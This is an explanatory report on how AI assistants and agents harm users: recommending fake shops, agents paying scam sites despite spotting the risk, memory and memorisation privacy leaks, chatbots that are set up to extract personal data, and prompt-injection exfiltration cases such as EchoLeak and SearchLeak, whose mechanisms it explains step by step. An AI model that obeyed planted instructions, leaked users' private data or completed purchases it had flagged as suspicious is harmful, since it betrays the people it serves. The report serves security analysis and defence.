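Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026. It asked each assistant the same questions about 151 brands, including where to buy their products, whether they shipped internationally and what their regional websites were. The test produced 6,795 answers, an average of 15 per brand from each assistant, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* ("ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity send shoppers to fake shops").

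Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% of all answers. According to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on a report in The Verge, the assistants recommended the site as a place to shop in 57% of these cases, mentioned it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%. Roughly one answer in 20 therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers with risky sites, so the other two assistants together did so in only a few per cent of theirs.

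The results fit the explanation that assistants do worse when they have less information. Antipov reports that risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, and that 16% of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery contained such links. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and, according to Focal News, recommended it as "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items".

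"Risky" covers more than fraud. Podqi counted shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned addresses, and it counted a site even when the assistant advised against it. Focal News gives a figure of more than 18% for fake, infringing or "invalid" sites, so the total seems to depend heavily on what Podqi includes. Podqi also has a commercial interest, since its 2025 announcement, published by Licensing International, offers brands a service that finds fake shops and gets them taken down.

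The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. The assistants may have improved, or the web pages behind the answers may have changed. The questions were written in advance, so the test doesn't measure how many real shoppers followed such links or lost money. Google and OpenAI responded that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites, while Perplexity pointed to its scores in independent tests.

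Earlier tests looked at login pages, where a wrong address can lead someone to give away a bank password. In 2025 Netcraft asked GPT-4.1-based models for the login pages of 50 major brands. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbots Frequently Get Login URLs Wrong, Netcraft Warns* reports that 34% of the suggested addresses were inactive, unrelated or potentially dangerous. The models had made up most of these addresses.

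In June 2026 Netcraft put similar questions about large banks and retailers to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 1.7% of 2,905 answers contained a link to a site that attackers controlled. The earlier figure was about twenty times higher, but it also included dead and irrelevant addresses, so the two can't be compared directly. In one answer, Copilot's first link was a phishing page that imitated the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo.

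Assistants also give out wrong telephone numbers. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a marketing agency's test with 178 questions about companies' numbers. A wrong number usually just wastes the caller's time, but scammers have also got their own numbers into answers. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) records that people lost money after trusting fake customer service numbers shown by Google's and OpenAI's systems.

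### Ordinary search has scams too

People found fake shops through search engines long before they had AI assistants. Podqi warned in an announcement in Licensing International that such sites could reach the front page of Google within days. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake ALDI shop that held the top advertising slot in a Google search for a television on wheels. Google's AI summary on the same page correctly noted that ALDI didn't sell one.

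Podqi and Netcraft tested only AI services, so their figures can't show whether shoppers would have been safer with an ordinary search engine. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both on the same day and record which sites people chose to buy from. The closest evidence is a Fudan University study, summarised by Netcraft, in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of the traditional tricks scammers use to climb search rankings, but material written for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. Assistants may therefore be safer than a list of links against old methods, but lose part of that advantage as scammers adapt.

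Assistants also present results differently from search engines. A list of ten links makes the shopper compare them, and may show the real shop next to the fake. When an assistant calls a particular shop official, users don't pick a link at random, so their risk can be higher than the 0.28% share of malicious links in Netcraft's answers, which contained about seven links each. A Columbia Journalism Review study of how AI search tools cite news found that the tools' authoritative tone makes it hard for users to tell accurate information from inaccurate.

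The problem probably predates assistants, but they seem to have changed how much a bad result harms the person who gets it. They may show fewer scams than a search page but lead a larger share of people to act on the ones they show. Users can still check whether a shop appears elsewhere. A Tom's Guide writer who learned about fake stores "the hard way" considers it a warning sign if a shop appears only in an AI answer.

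### When the agent does the buying

An agent that buys on the user's behalf removes even that check, unless it does the check itself. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation survey in which 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the last weekend of November 2026, though many of them presumably wanted only advice.

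Wu and colleagues tested how such agents behave on fraudulent sites. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, in 26 languages, on their own computers and gave agents everyday requests such as booking a rental. Every scam site showed a clear sign of fraud before the final step, such as making a payment or entering a password. They also built 53 legitimate sites, because otherwise an agent that refused every purchase would get a perfect score.

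Agents running on six models made 2,262 attempts on the scam sites and took the final step in 492 of them, or 22%. The rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers have probably trained the models harder to protect passwords, because a request for one is suspicious on many sites, while shops normally ask for money.

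Most of these failures involved scams that the models could recognize. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models identified 97% of the fraudulent sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 220 of the 492 failures, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rental, but paid it anyway. Another paid 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus.

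Agents that voiced a concern but still went ahead usually gave the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. Others read the same kind of request as a limit on what they could accept, and stopped. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. The agents' stated reasons may not be the real causes, but they suggest that agents need a clearer rule about what a request authorises, as well as better knowledge of fraud.

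When the user's request included a one-sentence warning that some sites might be scams, the three models tested with it were deceived less often, by 24 percentage points. Telling them that the payments were real had almost no effect. The warning also reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. If one purchase in 1,000 were at a scam site, then in every 4,000 purchases the warning would prevent about one fraud and stop about 120 legitimate purchases. If the agent asked the user when it was unsure, a false alarm would delay a legitimate purchase by a few seconds instead of stopping it.

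The experiment doesn't give a rate for ordinary shopping. Every attempt began on the website, so it didn't measure how likely an agent is to find a fake shop. Wu and colleagues also added the warning signs to about half the scam sites, because many real frauds show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive. An agent that judged only the page would miss those frauds. It could look for other evidence, but when the researchers let two models consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

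*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes another November test that supports the same conclusion. Across 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus never bought it, so the weakness is not inherent in shopping agents. Several models in the ScamWorld test belong to their developers' lighter and cheaper ranges, and stronger models may do better on that test too.

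Agents make mistakes even at honest shops. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and they succeeded about 57% of the time. They often failed to find out what the shopper needed, or bought the wrong product. OpenAI's dots ask the user to approve every purchase, which helps if the user checks the seller and the terms as well as the price. Someone who tells an agent to spend up to $200 has not agreed to send that money to a stranger, but according to Roberts it is still unclear who is liable when an agent makes a rogue purchase.

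## How does private information escape in ordinary use?

An agent can also give away its user's private information, often without a scammer or an attack like EchoLeak. Suppose a man asks an assistant how to tell his employer that he has epilepsy. He considers the question private, but once it is on a company's servers, it can reach many other people. Companies can trace the routes it might take before they release an assistant, using privacy threat modelling methods such as *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026).

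### What the assistant keeps

The company that runs an assistant usually stores the conversation, and many assistants also save details from it in their memory unless the user turns that feature off. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) examined what ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika retain. In June and July 2026 they held about 3,800 conversations, posing as two invented people who had given the assistants personal details ranging from age to health. The details were unusual, so an assistant that later repeated one had almost certainly remembered it rather than guessed it.

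The memories users could see contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. If an assistant stored 50 details about the man, he would see about 40 of them, and he couldn't tell whether his epilepsy was among the other ten. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants disclosed, but all five assistants still disclosed some information, including details about health and self-harm.

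Assistants also stored more when users pasted in text containing words such as "remember". Such words increased storage by 25% in Copilot, 15% in Claude and 10% in Gemini. People write them to each other in notes and emails, but an assistant may take them as a request to save the text. Someone who pastes in a sister's email to get help with a reply may therefore leave a lasting record of the sister, who never used the assistant. The test used only two invented people, so the differences between products may not hold for other users.

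### Who reads it

Staff may read the conversation too. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some in full, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the conversations doubted that users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats.

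*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories above the conversation, which sometimes includes what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI warns that its privacy filter can miss uncommon identifiers. For example, a filter can easily delete a man's name but keep the detail that he is the only left-handed piano tuner in his town, which could identify him.

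Human review is useful. According to Cox, the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter people less, which a company probably couldn't do without looking at conversations. The dispute is mainly about whether users know that people may read their chats. Anthropic uses human review for users who have turned on a setting that allows it, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. OpenAI didn't answer at first when asked where it tells users, then pointed to a help page after the report came out. Two users have since filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

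In Europe, removing usernames may not be enough to comply with data protection law. Constantin points to a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient could not identify them.

### What the model memorises

Developers also use conversations to train models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. If a passage occurs often enough in the training data, the model may learn to predict all of it and can then reproduce it when given the beginning, which is called memorisation. The passage isn't stored as a separate record that someone could delete. Jarin and colleagues quote Britain's data protection regulator, which wrote in draft guidance that erasing personal data may require retraining or deleting the model.

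Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reveal real people's names and phone numbers from its training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises later work by Carlini's group, which found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a text is repeated in the training data, and when the prompt supplies more of the surrounding text. Nasr and colleagues then extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and showed that ChatGPT was vulnerable too. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs they examined. They were trying to extract it, so an ordinary user would see far less.

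More recent models still memorise long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to recover copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4%. Most of the attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%. All four models now have successors, which the study didn't cover.

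Results for Harry Potter are weak evidence about whether a model will memorise one man's question about epilepsy. Repetition increases memorisation, and copies and quotations of the novel are all over the internet, whereas he typed his question once. None of these studies recovered a user's private conversation from a model trained on it.

Researchers can also mistake other abilities for memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat text from its prompt whether or not it saw that text in training. A sound test therefore also measures how often the model repeats comparable text that it can't have seen, and counts only the difference. Models can also guess many personal details. If a prompt gives the name Maria Jansen, a model may produce a Gmail address built from that name without having seen it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize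 Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), several multilingual models got only a few email addresses right, and those overlapped heavily with clues in the prompts. *Hubble* (2025) avoids the problem by training models on planted biographies, so that researchers know which personal details each model has seen.

Memorisation therefore looks like a serious risk for information that many web pages repeat, and a much smaller one for something a user mentions once.

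### Links that search engines find

Users publish some conversations themselves, often without realising it. A share button typically copies the conversation to a web page with its own address, which the user can send to a friend. If a search engine indexes the page, strangers can find it too.

ChatGPT users had to select an option to make a shared chat discoverable, but many still didn't understand what it did. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, treats this as evidence that privacy settings are hard to design. OpenAI removed the option at the end of July 2025, saying it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 of these conversations on Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, puts the number exposed at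 almost 100,000, so a single search evidently finds only a small part of them.

Elon Musk used OpenAI's embarrassment to promote his own chatbot, Grok. Later that August, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, and that Grok's share button had no warning that shared conversations could become public. Meta's AI app published shared chats in a feed called Discover, and many users did not realise their highly personal conversations were appearing there.

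The same thing happened to Claude users in July 2026. Some of the conversations reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, which anyone who read them could use to take the money. Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats and that people who share a conversation are making it public. This is accurate about the technology, but someone who sends a link to their wife means to share the conversation only with her. Nolan found that the conversations had disappeared from search results, but many of the links still worked for anyone who had them.

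### Courts that ask for it

Deleting a conversation doesn't erase it from the company's records if a court has ordered the company to keep it. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and they wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for its users. On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). VentureBeat reports that the order exempted ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers, and that OpenAI kept the data in a separate system open to a small number of legal and security staff.

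The publishers also sought users' conversations, originally 120 million of them. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of these, all but about 2,000, had nothing to do with the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). Wang considered the protections adequate, and a district judge later upheld her orders, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so the people who wrote them had no way of knowing they would be handed over in a lawsuit.

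Courts sometimes seek one particular person's chats with an assistant. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 12 legal cases that had used chat histories. The true number is probably higher, since reporters can only count the cases they find. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with an assistant the way the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer.

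### Databases left open

The largest exposure came from Chat & Ask AI, an app that lets users talk to models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its maker claims more than 50 million users. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes how a security researcher named Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the app's database was misconfigured. The files held complete chat histories, including requests for help with suicide. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (9 February 2026) also covers the leak.

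Harry could read the messages, but that doesn't prove that a criminal did. The case does show that using a well-known model doesn't protect a conversation that another business stores insecurely. It was also much larger than the sharing incidents, although leaked links are easier for journalists to find and readers to understand.

An assistant can also expose data by giving bad advice to the people who look after it. In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice and exposed large amounts of sensitive data, including users' data, to unauthorised engineers for over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A human expert could have given the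 same bad advice, but a colleague would normally have had to decide to post it.

### What a model can work out

Removing names makes all these exposures less harmful, but a reader can often identify the speaker from what they say. A man who mentions that his tablets stop him driving and that he catches the number 4 tram past the cathedral has narrowed down both his illness and his city. Language models can make such deductions cheaply and for many people at once. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3 inferred people's location, income, age and sex. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines what happens when models combine traces, each perhaps harmless alone, that a person has left in different public places.

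Information can also leak into an assistant's writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a secret word in their system prompt, were told not to reveal it, and then wrote stories. A guesser saw a story and chose the secret word from two options, so chance would give 50%. The guesser was right 79.3% of the time with Llama 4, 78.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 77.6% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 70.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 14 of 30 trials with Opus, the guesser named the exact word within 20 rounds.

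GPT-5.4 did better, at 41.9%, and the guesser named its word only once in 30 trials. But a score well below 50% also reveals information, because it shows that the story avoids the secret. When GPT-5.4 was told to avoid everything associated with the word, the guesser's score fell to 8.8%, so choosing the opposite of the guesser's answer would have been right about 91% of the time. This was hard to exploit in practice. Even when the guesser was told to look for conspicuous gaps, its score rose above 50% only with Opus, to 59.5%.

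Revealing a word in a story matters less than revealing a diagnosis, and nobody has shown that an assistant's letter to an employer would reveal the user's epilepsy in this way. But many assistants put memories of the user into the same input as everything else, so telling the assistant not to mention one of them may not be enough to keep it private.

### Chatbots that ask

In the examples so far, users volunteered private information. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could be set up to draw it out. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of four system prompts with one of three open models: Mistral 7B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Participants could talk about whatever they liked and learned the full purpose of the study only afterwards.

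| Chatbot | What it did | Personal information it obtained | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Almost none | Low risk |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | The most, level with user-benefits | Riskier and less trustworthy than the benign one |
| User-benefits | Helped first, then asked | As much as the direct one | Riskier and less trustworthy than the benign one |
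| Reciprocal | Helped and asked, but also offered sympathy, other people's stories and a promise of confidentiality | Less than the direct one, significantly more than the benign one | About as trustworthy as the benign one |

More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three prying chatbots disclosed personal data. When the researchers instead offered a form for entering the same kind of data in return for a more personal chat, only 24% of people filled in any of it. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health.

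The direct chatbot collected more information than the sympathetic, reciprocal one, but some of it was false. One participant said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given fake details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefits chatbots and four to the reciprocal one. Nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with the reciprocal chatbot, though a few found its stories inauthentic. A fraudster would probably prefer the reciprocal chatbot even though it collected less, because a larger share of its information was true and the victims suspected nothing.

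The participants were paid volunteers using a university's website, and they may have been more careless, or more cautious, than they would be at home. The three models are also old, and the largest extracted the most personal information, so newer ones may well extract more. Building such a chatbot takes little skill, since only the system prompt differed between the chatbots designed to extract personal information and the benign one. Zhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's store alone offers more than three million custom chatbots.

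### The rules that come with information

Such leaks can violate users' privacy even when the users shared the information themselves. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. It holds that the rules of the setting in which someone shared information still apply when it is passed on. Whether passing it on is acceptable depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender obtained it. If a patient tells her doctor that she is pregnant, the doctor may tell a midwife but not the patient's employer, although the fact is equally private in both cases.

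By this standard, a shared link that reaches Google breaks the rules even though the user pressed the button, because the user meant it for a friend. The theory also explains why secrecy alone is a bad goal for an assistant. An agent that booked medical appointments without mentioning any illness would be useless. An assistant has to judge what each recipient needs to know, and the one that told a landlord about a tenant's visit to a fertility clinic failed to do this.

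*Loose Lips* (2026) tested whether leading models respect these rules when they hold memories about a user and talk to another model on the user's behalf, and found that they largely do not. Models that prioritized finishing the task leaked more. This makes sense, because mentioning the fertility appointment would explain why Thursday is impossible and help the agent settle the date. Models that reason at length before answering leaked more than versions that don't, which the researchers had not expected. Smaller models often leaked more than larger ones, so greater ability doesn't always make the problem worse.

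Leaks also increased as conversations went on, and when the other model was a reasoning model. A landlord's agent could therefore get more private information from a tenant's agent just by continuing to discuss the appointment, even if it wasn't set up to seek that information. This matters more as agents begin to make arrangements with each other without their users watching.

Assistants can also leak private information through email. When Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails for their invented users, it disclosed stored details to the recipient at a rate of 31.9%, some of them highly sensitive. They call this a proof of concept and cite it as an example of what can happen when an attacker has written the material the assistant reads, so the rate in ordinary correspondence may be much lower.

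## How can an attacker make an assistant hand over private data?

When Gemini wrote emails for the fictional users in a study by Jarin and colleagues, it disclosed some of the information it had stored about them. An attacker wants to choose what the assistant discloses and to receive it. Prompt injection, in which an assistant treats planted text as instructions, can make both possible, but only if the assistant has certain kinds of access.

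### Three conditions for a theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named three conditions that together make it possible for an attacker to steal private data through an assistant. The assistant can read the private data, it also reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out.

Suppose an accountant has an assistant that reads her inbox, opens her clients' files and sends email. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One is from a stranger and contains instructions to look up a client's bank details and forward them to him. The assistant may do it, because his instructions reach the model in the same stream of text as hers. She gets her summary and may never notice the email the assistant sent him.

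An attacker would get nothing worth stealing from an assistant that had no access to the user's files or mailbox. But that assistant could answer only general questions, and people connect their accounts because they want more than that.

She could instead keep the assistant from reading anything an outsider has written, so that the stranger couldn't instruct it. But then it couldn't answer clients or look things up on the web. Outsiders' text is also hard to exclude completely, because it gets into a firm's own files whenever somebody saves an attachment or copies a passage from a website.

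Removing the assistant's ability to send data is often the least disruptive defense. The assistant might still obey the stranger and collect the bank details, but it would show them only to the accountant. She would have to send her own replies, which she may prefer to do anyway. Willison notes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave.

It is hard to find every way an assistant can send data out. A web address can carry data, because whoever runs a website can see the full address each visitor requests. An assistant that can display a link or load a picture from the internet can therefore leak data even if it has no email tool. Willison lists 14 earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Grok. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, but researchers kept finding more.

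Users who connect tools from different vendors can create the combination themselves, and then no single vendor can fix it. A single tool can also meet all the conditions. For example, a connector for GitHub, where programmers store their code, let an assistant read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

Removing one condition stops the theft but not all damage. A planted instruction could still make the assistant distort the accountant's summary or, if it has permission, delete her files.

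### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot met all the conditions. It answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could reach it by email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the EchoLeak attack worked. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with other documents that might help it answer. The instructions lead the model to take the most sensitive information in its input and write it into the web address of a picture. When the employee's browser displays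 the answer, it automatically requests the picture, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The employee still has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. In Aim's demonstration, questions on various topics worked.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this. The attack succeeded because safeguards of several different types failed, one after another.

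| Stage | Safeguard | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | It did not recognise them |
| Copilot retrieves the email to answer a question | A barrier between outsiders' text and internal data | The model's input had no such barrier |
| The answer contains an outside web address | A filter that removes outside addresses | It missed this one |
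| The browser requests the picture | A list of sites that may supply pictures | The list was too permissive |
| The employee reads the answer | References to the documents Copilot used | They left out the email |

Microsoft could fix the classifier, the filter and the list, since each was software with a gap in it. The missing barrier between trusted and untrusted data is harder to fix. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim co-founder Adir Gruss says the basic flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

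According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could take whatever was in the model's input, meaning the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched and details such as the names of the user and the company. One email therefore could not expose a company's entire archives. An employee who asked about a merger would have exposed more than one who asked about the canteen menu. The attack also took skill to develop, as Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot worked.

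Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss considered this very slow and attributed the delay partly to the newness of the problem, which Aim had to explain to several Microsoft teams. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

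INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates EchoLeak as critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The score measures what an attacker could do with the flaw, not whether anyone has exploited it.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers. Gruss, slightly more cautious, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them. Only Microsoft can search its records for signs of an attack, so the public has to rely largely on its word. The lack of complaints from customers is weak evidence that no attack happened because, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or picture.

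EchoLeak was a proof of concept, a demonstration by researchers that an attack works. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection caused a concrete loss of data from an AI product in general use. This is too strong if readers take it to mean a crime, because their own timeline records no attacks outside research. EchoLeak was also less new than its fame suggests, since Willison lists earlier demonstrations. Its main novelty was that the victim did not have to click anything or direct the assistant to the attacker's text.

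### What came back after the fix

In January 2026 another security company, Varonis, published *Reprompt*, which describes an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. The victim had to click once, on a link to a genuine Microsoft website. The link opened Copilot with a question already filled in, and Copilot acted on it as though the user had typed it.

The attacker could then ask Copilot more questions, such as where the user lived, which files they had opened that day and what holidays they had planned. Closing the chat did not stop the theft. Copilot's safeguard against sending personal details to outside sites didn't cover every request. Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. The business version of Copilot was not vulnerable to Reprompt.

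Five months later, however, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that a similar link also worked against the business version. One click could make Copilot search the victim's mail, calendar and company files, which might contain salary figures, acquisition plans or one-time login codes for other services. A SearchLeak attacker could choose what Copilot searched for, whereas EchoLeak could take only what Copilot had loaded when an employee asked it something.

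Safeguards failed at three points in SearchLeak. Copilot did not distinguish text in a link from a request by its user, the software that makes answers safe to display acted too late, and the list of approved sites was too permissive. Copilot's list of approved sites had also failed a year earlier, in EchoLeak, but through a different gap.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official advisory of 4 June, rates SearchLeak as critical but gives it a score of 6.5. The scoring formula gives a lower score to flaws that require the victim to act, and SearchLeak required a click. The advisory also records that nobody had exploited the flaw and that Microsoft had already fixed it.

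Varonis found another flaw, called CoSnitch, in the personal version of Copilot. It could expose data from other services that the user had connected to Copilot. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* reports that Microsoft received the details in December 2025 and released its fixes on 18 August 2026. A criminal who had found the same flaw could have used it throughout those roughly eight months.

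Microsoft's products appear so often here partly because companies use them widely and researchers therefore study them. Other developers' assistants can leak data too. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a test in which a web page got Anthropic's Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer. Claude could do this without an email tool because every request for a web page also sends information to the site's owner. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping Claude's page-reading tool from following links in the pages it had fetched.

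That repair makes Claude a little worse at research, which often involves following links. It also leaves all three conditions in place, since Claude still knows things about its users, reads pages by strangers and sends requests to websites. The same is true of Copilot after each of its repairs. Companies buy Copilot because it can search their mail and files, so the vendor has to keep blocking individual routes for attacks to get in and data to get out without removing that ability.

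### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, but there are signs that criminals have started using the method too. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, writes that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint reported attacks on AI systems in actual use, and lists stolen data and passwords among the results. CraftedSignal (2026) cites an April 2026 Google study that found malicious attempts on public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

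These reports are good evidence that people are attempting these attacks, but weaker evidence of how much anyone has lost. A planted instruction on a web page counts as an attempt even if no assistant reads it, or if the assistants that read it have no private data to reveal. A rise of 32% also means little without the starting number. To confirm a theft, investigators would need to identify a victim, establish what data was taken and find a record that connects the loss to the planted text.

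That record may be hard to find. EchoLeak would have looked like a display error. Someone who fell for SearchLeak would have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then perhaps a strange answer. By then the data would have been gone. A victim who later suffered a fraud would have little reason to connect it with either incident, so we can't conclude from the small number of public cases that such thefts are rare.

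Criminals might also skip prompt injection simply because they have easier ways to steal data connected to an assistant.

### Salesloft Drift: stealing the keys

In August 2025, thieves copied large amounts of data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Unlike EchoLeak, this was a real crime, but the thieves do not seem to have needed the chatbot's model. The theft therefore does not prove that attackers can talk chatbots into giving up secrets.

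Companies had connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records. Such connections rely on access tokens, which are strings of characters that let one program into another without a password. Anyone with a copy of a token can use it until somebody cancels it.

Salesloft said the thieves had access to its GitHub account between March and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. It said that from there they reached the cloud system that ran Drift and took Drift customers' tokens.

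Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to query customers' Salesforce databases directly and export the results. They then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which suggests that they were planning further break-ins. On 9 August they also used tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens for Drift on 20 August.

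The tokens gave the thieves direct access to the private data, so they could copy it without sending the chatbot a message or planting text for it to read. They could have taken just as much from a chatbot that was completely immune to prompt injection, or from an ordinary calendar program if customers had given it the same access and its maker had stored the tokens in the same place.

The theft is still relevant to anyone deploying an assistant, because a useful assistant needs keys to many services. The company that runs it may hold those keys for hundreds of customers, which makes that company an attractive target. The remedy is to give the assistant fewer keys, make them expire sooner and guard them better. Training the model to ignore planted text would not have protected Drift's customers.

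### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection, because language models don't separate instructions from data. He compares it to database attacks, which peaked around 2010, long after programmers first described them, and caused a decade of leaks before better defaults made them rare. He fears that businesses are now building language models into most of their software just as carelessly.

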